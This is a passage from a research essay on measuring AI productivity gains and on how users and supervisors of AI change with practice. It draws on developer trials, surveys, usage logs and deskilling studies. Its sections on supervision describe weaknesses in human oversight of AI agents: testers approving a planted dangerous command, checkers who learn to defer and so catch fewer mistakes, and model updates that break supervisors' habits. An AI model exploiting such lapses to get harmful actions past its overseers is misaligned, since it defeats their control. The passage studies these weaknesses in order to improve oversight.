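| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later results show AI now saving developers time, although both intervals include no effect. But a larger share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had trouble recruiting and keeping participants. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but liked using AI so much that they were reluctant to give it up. The later trial therefore tended to miss the developers who expected the most from AI.

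Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

METR thinks developers were reluctant to work without AI mainly because they expected more from it, but says the pay cut probably contributed. Refusals are therefore a poor measure of how much the tools had improved, because a developer who turned down $50 an hour to work without AI might have accepted $150.

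### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 4 hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 3.8 hours each and the other three take 1 hour each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 hours | 29.6 hours | −26% |
| The seven ordinary tasks and one of the others | 32 hours | 27.6 hours | −14% |
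| Only the seven ordinary tasks | 28 hours | 26.6 hours | −5% |

The AI and the developer are the same in every row. Randomisation cannot correct the difference, because the developer withholds the tasks before they can be randomly assigned. The trial can still give a fair estimate of AI's effect on tasks that people are willing to do without it, but a company deciding whether to pay for AI needs to know the effect on all its work.

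A trial will also underestimate the time AI saves if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. If AI cuts task times by 40 per cent for a quarter of developers and by 5 per cent for the rest, the average saving is about 14 per cent. If everyone in the first group declines to join, the trial will show a saving of only 5 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that developers can tell which tasks AI will shorten. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. If the tasks that developers withheld resemble those tasks, including them would raise the average speedup. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

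After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest no-AI tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Unfinished tasks were a smaller concern in the first trial, where developers who completed everything they had committed to were slowed by 21 per cent when using AI, close to the overall result.

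The time a task took had also become harder to measure. By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for a while without supervision. Suppose a task would take 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the work, and does something else for the 40 minutes the agent runs. One participant could report only the 20 minutes of active time, a 56 per cent reduction, while another could report the full 60 minutes, a 33 per cent increase.

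METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true benefit. That is reasonable if the missing people and tasks are the main source of error, though the timing problem could bias the estimates in either direction. Based on conversations with participants, METR also believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

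### Why the change cannot be credited to learning

AI slowed 16 developers by 19 per cent at first, and it saved the ten who returned 18 per cent of their time after several months' more practice. If the two estimates were independent, the gap between them would be a little larger than chance usually produces. But they cover different groups, so the gap is not a reliable measure of learning. A proper comparison would use the same ten people both times, and even then they might have learned at a different rate from the six who did not return.

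The AI also changed between the two trials. Developers did most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. By the second trial, agents could take on larger pieces of work, and some developers told METR that they now attempted different tasks, of kinds that suited agents. The new tools and more suitable tasks would have improved developers' results even if their skill had not changed.

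Comparing the returning developers (−18 per cent) with the new recruits (−4 per cent) does not separate the effect of the new tools from that of practice, because the recruits had not necessarily used AI any less. The recruits also worked on different kinds of project, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

The missing data also doesn't all bias the results in the same direction. If the developers keenest on AI withheld the tasks where it helps them most, the true improvement since early 2025 is larger than it looks, and more of it is due to learning and better tools. The trial cannot separate the effects of those two causes.

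### Comparing two models on one fixed task

One alternative METR proposed was to give everyone the same task instead of letting developers choose their own, and it has since tried a version of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training). The researchers randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

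Nobody in this design has to work without AI or has a chance to withhold a task. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one model will look better only because its users are more experienced. But the pilot measures how much more one model helps than another, so measuring how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI would still require a control group. The comparison could also be unfair to one model if most participants had more practice with the other.

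Researchers can use a fixed task only once with each person. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes regular tests of people working with the latest coding agents, notes that engineers who have already seen a task will be much better at it. It estimates that 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field. To follow how one engineer improves with practice, researchers would need a steady supply of new tasks that are equally hard.

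METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part if they risked losing AI altogether. An expertise-based trial would let habitual AI users keep using AI, but it would compare people who may differ in ability.

### What developers report about themselves

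Surveys can reach people who refuse to join trials. METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026, and reported the answers in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. About a quarter were software engineers, more than a third were academics or PhD students, and the rest included other researchers, company founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times its value without AI.

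The gap between speed and value can arise even when everyone answers accurately, because people change what they do once they have AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half writing code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but does not speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and so produces four documents a day as before, but four code changes instead of 0.8.

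The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 4.8 with it, an uplift of 67 per cent. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 24 without it, an uplift of 200 per cent. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by 124 per cent. All three figures are correct, but the first two measure the speedup on different sets of work, and the third measures the increase in value.

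This adjustment is also a form of learning. As users find out what AI does well, they give it more of that work, so they save more time on their current tasks even if the AI has not become faster at any of them. Some of the new work may not be worth much. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data, which would once have taken far too long but matters little to the project.

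More code does not necessarily mean more finished software either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. One reason may be that other people have to check the additional code, which the developer may not see. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision after firms adopted AI agents.

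The gains reported in METR's survey may be overstated. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed, on at least two questions, that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. It could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

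The survey is more useful for comparisons between groups or over time, provided that people exaggerate to a similar degree. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. But respondents gave all three answers at once, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. Someone impressed by the current tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time. METR hopes to survey the same people again so it can compare answers given a year apart.

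People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. This would fit with users becoming more skilled over time, but people who benefited early are also more likely to have kept using the tools. Experienced users may also do work that suits AI better, or remember less clearly how fast they worked without it.

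## What usage records show about experienced users

Company logs show what experienced users do without relying on their own estimates, and they cover far more people than any trial. Anthropic (2026) used such records in its March *Economic Index* report, which drew on a sample of one million conversations with Claude from a week in February. It compared users by tenure, the time since they signed up. Those with at least six months' tenure were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. (The report's summary gives the difference as 10 per cent, which is a relative figure.)

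Anthropic compared different people in the same week, so its figures do not show whether anyone improved over time. The technology site The Decoder may still be right that getting good results from AI "is a skill that improves with practice".

### What the controls remove

Experienced users might succeed more often because they ask for things Claude is good at, so Anthropic compared experienced and newer users within the same narrow kind of request, such as financial analysis of a particular company. This reduced the gap to about 3 points, which suggests that the other 2 came from the choice of tasks. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the language, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap rose to about 4 points.

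None of these controls accounts for how well the user knows the subject. An accountant and a first-year student can both ask for a company valuation, but the accountant will probably give Claude better figures and notice more mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. A user's knowledge of the subject can therefore look like skill at using AI.

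The controls may also remove some real learning. Long-standing users may have learned through practice which tasks suit Claude and when to switch to a stronger model, and comparing users within tasks would leave out that part of their proficiency.

How long people have used Claude is a crude measure of practice, because it ignores how often they use it and how much they have used other chatbots. Newcomers who had already practised on other chatbots would narrow the gap between new and experienced users, which could hide real learning.

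### Claude as the judge of success

Claude itself judged from each conversation whether it had succeeded. According to Anthropic's account of a pilot that let outside researchers study its usage data, such judgments depend on how researchers word the question, and errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

Researchers working with public conversations can check a model's judgements. Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label whether the user's task had been completed, then labelled 300 conversations themselves. They agreed with each other on 62 per cent, while the model's labels matched one researcher's on 52 per cent and the other's on 39 per cent. They had deliberately included many conversations of rare kinds, and they estimate agreement of 72 and 81 per cent on ordinary ones. The model often labelled a task "incomplete"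 when the user had no definite task, for example when they had typed only "Hi".

If Claude's judgements have the same tendency, experienced users could score higher by stating their tasks more clearly, even if the answers were no better. The evidence for that tendency comes from a different model answering a different question, so it shows only that such an error is possible.

### A tenure gap without any learning

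Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the gap. People may get better at using Claude through practice. Early adopters may have been different from the start, for example because more of them were programmers. Survivorship bias may also contribute, since the sample excludes people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

Differences in who joins early and who leaves can, on their own, produce a 5-point gap in success rates between experienced users and newcomers. Suppose strong users succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and weak users in 60 per cent, and neither group ever improves. Early adopters include slightly more strong users than today's newcomers do. Over the next six months, 20 per cent of the strong users and 60 per cent of the weak ones leave.

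| Group | Strong users | Weak users | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's newcomers | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Early adopters when they signed up | 60 | 40 | 72% |
| Early adopters still active today | 48 | 16 | 75% |

The long-standing users succeed 5 percentage points more often than the newcomers. Two of those points were there at the start, and the other three appeared because weak users left. Comparing users on the same task would not remove the gap if strong users are better at every task.

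This has also happened on the discussion site Reddit. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied posts there from 2007 to 2014. Users were about as active at the start as they would ever be, but average activity rose with time since a user's first post because the less active users left early. Combining users who joined in different years also hid a change in comment length. The average comment on the site got shorter over the years, but among people who joined in the same year and stayed, comments got longer after an initial drop.

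Comparing users by tenure at one point in time doesn't show how much people improve with practice, because it doesn't follow the same people. An evaluator who tested newcomers and added 5 points to predict their results in six months would be assuming that they will all stay and that they resemble the people who signed up earlier. The second assumption looks doubtful for Claude. In a later *Economic Index* report, Anthropic says that early adopters were highly technical and that the most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. Anthropic also uses tenure there as a rough measure of enthusiasm for AI.

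### Who comes back, and what changes within a few queries

Survivorship bias can occur only if people's early results affect whether they stay. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong link between the two in records from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. The records cover more than 250,000 queries from February to August 2025. Of first-time users who got an error, 10 per cent came back, compared with 53 per cent of those whose first attempt worked.

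These errors were software failures, so they do not prove that less skilled users leave. If errors happened at random, they would drive away skilled and unskilled users alike. But people who ask poor questions also get disappointing answers, and they may leave too.

Behaviour also changed quickly among people who kept using Asta. One of its two tools writes a report with citations. Between a user's first and fourth query, the rate of clicking on the evidence behind a claim rose by 27 per cent. The other tool returns a list of papers with short summaries, and the rate of clicking through to the papers fell by 24 per cent. Haddad and colleagues think users had learned that the summaries told them enough. Elsewhere, however, they treat clicking through to a paper as their main sign of success, and by that measure users were doing worse, so it is easier to see in the logs that habits changed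 than that results improved.

Haddad and colleagues also followed users through three stages. Broad exploration of a topic made up 61 per cent of first queries, 56 per cent of the second to tenth, and 53 per cent of later ones. They describe these as the same people at different stages, but say that fewer than 10 per cent of users make ten or more queries. (Elsewhere they imply that more than a third make over 15.) Some of the decline could have occurred because users who explore less were more likely to stay, unless the figure for first queries covers only people who later reached the last stage.

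### Fluent users and their failures

Another way to study experienced users is to look for signs of skill in what they type. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) did this with about 21,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The conversations date from May 2023 to July 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each conversation for 17 behaviours that count towards fluency, such as refining a request over several turns, and 7 that count against it, such as passively accepting an answer. It then rated the user's fluency as high, moderate, low or minimal. Other models looked for failures and classified them as visible if the user gave some sign that something had gone wrong.

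The models found at least one failure in 64 per cent of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24 per cent for the least fluent. Fluent users also brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale against 1.5, and they more often got part of what they wanted after a failure. Combining the paper's percentages gives this breakdown.

| Out of 100 conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
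|---|---|---|
| Visible failures only | 38 | 3 |
| Both visible and invisible failures | 12 | 1 |
| Invisible failures only | 14 | 20 |
| No failure found | 36 | 76 |

Potts and Sudhof emphasise that less fluent users more often leave with a wrong answer without realising it. The table supports this for conversations in which every failure was invisible. But when conversations with both visible and invisible failures are included, 26% of the most fluent users' conversations contained an invisible failure, compared with 21% for the least fluent. Fluent users caught many errors, but they also attempted harder work, in which there were more errors to miss.

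Part of the paradox comes from how the study defines fluency. Pushing back against a bad answer counts as fluent behaviour, and it also makes the failure visible. An expert who gets a good answer at once has no reason to push back, and so may receive a low fluency rating. The link between fluency and failure may therefore exist as much because failures prompt fluent behaviour as because fluent users run into failures. Potts and Sudhof did find that fluency went with more success after they adjusted for task complexity, conversation length and some other factors. Even this result is hard to interpret, because conversations often become long when something has gone wrong.

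The study rates conversations and does not follow people over time, so it cannot show how anyone became fluent. But its results give reason to doubt the size of Anthropic's 5-point tenure gap. If experienced users complain about bad answers while newcomers accept them, a model judging the transcripts could give newcomers too much credit, and the true gap would be larger. If the model favors clearly stated tasks, it could give experienced users too much credit, and the true gap would be smaller. Nobody has measured how large either error is in Anthropic's data.

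### Following the same people

The best evidence so far on whether individuals improve comes from Hicke and Tomlinson. They followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had appeared in the usage records in the previous three months so that most of the sample would be new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

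Individual users barely changed with experience. Their task completion rose by between 0 and 2 per cent, and their sentences became 6 to 10 per cent longer. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and eventual heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. A company that compared its heavy users with everyone else could easily mistake these differences for the result of practice.

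Copilot users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. The later Copilot users wrote more complex messages, whereas Claude's newer users bring simpler tasks. Late adopters may therefore be more or less sophisticated than early ones, so researchers need data on the specific service to correct for the difference.

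The unreliable completion labels could have hidden some improvement, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same labels showed much larger differences between light and heavy users. Averaging over quarters is a more serious problem. For someone active on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so anything learned on the second day would hardly show.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, suggest that habits do form that early. They followed 7,955 WildChat users and analyzed how people phrased their opening requests separately from what they asked for. Users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five sessions most had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. These differed from person to person and showed no sign of converging on an expert style. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing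 became more varied again, so a new model may lead users to resume some of their experimenting.

People who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions also went on using the service for longer. This links staying to something the users did themselves, so it provides evidence on survivorship that the Asta errors could not. However, Zhu and colleagues did not measure success, and someone with fixed phrasing can still learn to supply better background material or check answers more carefully. WildChat users are also unusual, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled the heaviest Copilot users more than typical ones.

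Together these studies make it likely that much of Anthropic's gap existed before the users had much practice, but they do not rule out learning. About half of Copilot conversations in 2024 were simple factual lookups, which leave little to learn. People use Claude for longer and more complicated work, where six months of practice could matter more.

### Records that would separate the explanations

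To find out, Anthropic would need each user's history from the first conversation onwards, including the histories of people who left.

| Possible cause of the gap | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Practice | The same person's early and later conversations |
| Different early adopters | First conversations of people who signed up at different times |
| Weak users leaving | First conversations of those who stayed and those who left |
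| A better model | Newcomers' first conversations before and after an update |

Suppose that people who sign up in January succeed in 70 per cent of their first conversations. Those who will still be active in July start at 73 per cent and reach 76 per cent by July. July's newcomers succeed in 72 per cent, so a comparison made that month shows experienced users 4 points ahead. The people who stayed were 3 points ahead from the start and improved by another 3. But newcomers' results also rose by 2 points between January and July, probably because the model got better, so only 1 point of the experienced users' improvement can be attributed to practice.

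That calculation assumes that July's newcomers are no more skilled than January's, and that a better model helps everyone equally. A company could avoid the first assumption by randomly choosing when each person gets access, then comparing people who have had it from the start with people who have just received it. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes this comparison.

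Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons, because individual users' histories are sensitive. Microsoft has not released the Copilot conversations, the public version of the Asta data leaves out user identifiers, and the researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw only totals for groups of conversations. Even a complete set of histories could not be used to measure uplift, because it would not include people working without AI.

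## How people who supervise AI change with practice

Usage records show what people ask an AI system to do, but rarely how well anyone checked the result. People who supervise AI, such as programmers reviewing its code or doctors using it to examine patients, need to notice its mistakes. Practice can make them better at this if they learn where the system tends to fail. It can also make them worse if they check less because the system is usually right.

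Suppose an insurance clerk checks an AI system that reads claim forms. The system reads 95 per cent of the forms correctly, and all its mistakes are on handwritten forms, which make up a tenth of the total. In a session of 30 forms, the clerk can expect to see about three handwritten forms and one or two mistakes, which is too few to reveal that handwriting is the problem. There is a 21 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. After 1,000 forms the clerk will have seen about 50 mistakes, enough to notice the pattern if someone points out which answers were wrong. But the clerk will also have approved about 950 correct answers, and may have stopped looking closely. A study that ends after 30 forms is too short to detect either the clerk's learning or the loss of attention.

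### Seventy-four experiments, ten with feedback

Most experiments on people working with AI resemble that 30-form session. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 such studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Having the AI explain its answers or state how confident it was made no clear difference.

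Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the studies gave people little chance to learn. They recorded the design of all 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand, and didn't tell participants the right answer after they decided. Only 10 of the 74 gave this outcome feedback. Of those 10, only 3 examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, while the other 7 reported an average over all cases. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate review of 124 studies, of which only 6 gave feedback.

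The reanalysis measures synergy, which is the performance of people working with AI minus that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |
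| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to +0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to +0.28) |

Feedback made the clearest difference when the AI explained its answers. This makes sense because a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer until they learn how often such explanations are wrong.

But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results in the reanalysis come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and those 24 come from at most five publications. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The pattern persisted when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics in the original meta-analysis, but the studies may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

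The reanalysis is consistent with the 2024 average but suggests that this average describes people who have barely begun to learn. The reanalysis may also make learning look easier than it is on the job. Nearly all the results with feedback come from experiments that told people the right answer after every case, whereas a programmer who approves faulty code may not find out for months, if ever.

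### Better results with fewer mistakes caught

In the three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to go along with a better-performing AI when they had useful information about its accuracy. This improves results, but it differs from learning to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right. Someone who learns with practice to accept all its answers will also get 90 right, but will catch none of its 10 mistakes.

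| Out of 100 cases | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes that the checker corrects | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers that the checker wrongly changes | 11 | 1 |
| Correct final answers | 83 | 91 |

A study that measured only the final answers would find an 8-point improvement. But if the checker's job is to stop rare and dangerous actions, the first row matters most, and the checker now catches half as many mistakes as before.

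The same problem arises in debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Human judges who find out the right answer after each debate could learn to recognise misleading arguments, while those who never find out might only learn to prefer a confident style. An average over all of a judge's debates cannot show which of these happened, so researchers would need to compare early and late verdicts on equally hard questions. Experiments that use AI models as judges, such as those by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, cannot show how human judges change with practice.

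### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, outside the laboratory. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions.

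Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that people switch from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt.

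But these records do not show how many mistakes Claude made or how many of them users missed. Claude classified only 32 per cent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because Claude was too slow or because they had enough help to continue alone, among other reasons. If that 32 per cent share is the same for everyone, newcomers interrupt to correct or inform Claude in 1.6 of every 100 turns and experienced users in 2.9. Suppose also that experienced users set harder tasks, so that Claude makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 turns with them and in 10 with newcomers. Even if every such interruption fixed a mistake, both groups would catch only about 15 per cent of mistakes this way.

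The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may reflect who kept using the product, as may the link between tenure and success. Anthropic's own staff show the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how well people supervise.

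A later experiment measured whether people caught dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

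This is direct evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when they have to approve many requests. It is weaker evidence that each person becomes less careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Anthropic used the results to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

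Even if attention declines within a session, it may recover by the next day. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about supervision over months. The usage records cover longer periods, but they do not measure how many mistakes people catch.

Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything automatically. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Plans come up less often and involve bigger decisions, which may be why people examine them more closely.

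On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so usage records after that date will be harder to interpret. An increase in sessions that run without human approval could mean that users trust Claude more, or only that they kept the default.

### Updates that break what users have learned

An update can make a supervisor's knowledge of a system's weaknesses outdated. Suppose the insurance clerk has learned to read every handwritten form herself or himself and accept the AI's reading of typed ones. The clerk gets 9 out of 10 handwritten forms right. After an update, the AI reads handwriting perfectly but starts to misread 3 of every 90 typed forms.

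| Out of 100 forms | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 correct | 97 correct |
| AI and clerk, with the clerk's habits unchanged | 99 correct | 96 correct |

The AI has improved, but the clerk and the AI together now do worse than before, and worse than the AI would alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example it is 92 out of 95, or 97 per cent, but all three new mistakes are on forms that the clerk no longer checks.

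The clerk could adapt after finding a few of the new mistakes, but someone who no longer checks typed forms may not find them for a long time. An evaluator who measures performance just after the update will see the clerk do worse than before, even if the clerk later adapts and does better than ever.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people do not start checking closely again each time a model changes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases. If many users had become more cautious after each release, those turns would probably have become shorter for a while. However, the figure describes only about one turn in a thousand, and the number of users was growing quickly, so some users could easily have become more cautious without it showing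 in the figure.

### Detection without AI in colonoscopy

A supervisor usually needs to be able to do a task without AI to notice when the AI has missed something. Deskilling means losing that ability or failing to gain it. Some of the most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

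Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

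Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31 per cent lower.

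The doctors may have got used to the software pointing out growths and searched less carefully when it was off, rather than lost the ability to recognise adenomas. The study includes 734 procedures with AI, an average of only 39 per doctor, although the doctors had also used it during the excluded procedures. Doctors with 8 to 39 years' experience seem unlikely to lose a visual skill so quickly. Patients would be affected either way, but a careless habit might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

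The fall may also have had causes other than AI, such as the time of year or changes in which patients came to the clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, which it notes was not randomised and covered short periods in one country.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

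| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate clearly changed from before AI to after it. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with any change between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI entirely in the last phase, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without it, so any habit of relying on the software may have had a better chance to fade in Norway.

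The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Trainees might be expected to improve in that time, but after adjustment, these doctors had not clearly improved. Using AI may have held back their learning, or they may have had little left to learn about finding polyps of this size. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI could have helped distinguish these explanations.

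### Skills that people do not gain

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) directly tested whether AI stops people learning. In this randomised trial for Anthropic, 52 programmers who regularly used Python had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

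The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026), though in the paper the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), a skill that people need when they check an AI's work. One likely reason is that the AI users had less practice at fixing errors, since the typical AI user ran into only one during the tasks and the typical participant without AI ran into three.

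Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who mostly had it write or debug the code averaged 24 to 39 per cent, depending on their exact approach, while those who asked it to explain the code or the underlying concepts averaged 65 to 86 per cent. But only two to seven people used each approach, and they chose it themselves. More capable programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations, so telling everyone to ask for them might not raise scores as much.

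The trial covered about an hour with one library, Trio, and no participant's job depended on knowing it. None of them had used Trio before, so the trial shows that AI users learned less, not that they lost an existing skill. Shen and Tamkin suspect that coding agents would have a larger effect than the chat assistant, because agents leave people with less to do.

The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier also found slower learning, but the evidence is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people used clues to put six objects in order. They took a test without AI, spent 20 minutes under one of the conditions below, and then took another test without AI. A correct solution earned one point, and each request for help revealed one object's correct position and deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points.

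| Condition in the middle phase | Increase in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI help | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI help | 1.32 |

All three groups improved and ended with about the same accuracy. Those who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no AI. The difference in improvement between these two groups could easily be due to chance, since it passed only a lenient statistical test. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so the comparison between groups probably understates any effect on those who did.

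How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. This result is correlational because participants chose when to ask. The AI was always right, so the experiment could not test whether people learn to notice its mistakes.

People can also learn an AI's mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* describes a study in which medical trainees received advice from a consistently biased AI system. They later made the same kind of mistake without AI, although they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of case where the AI had been right. Such trainees would supervise that system poorly, because its mistakes would look correct to them. An average accuracy score could hide this if their improvement on some cases offset their mistakes on others.

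### When uplift rises because people get worse

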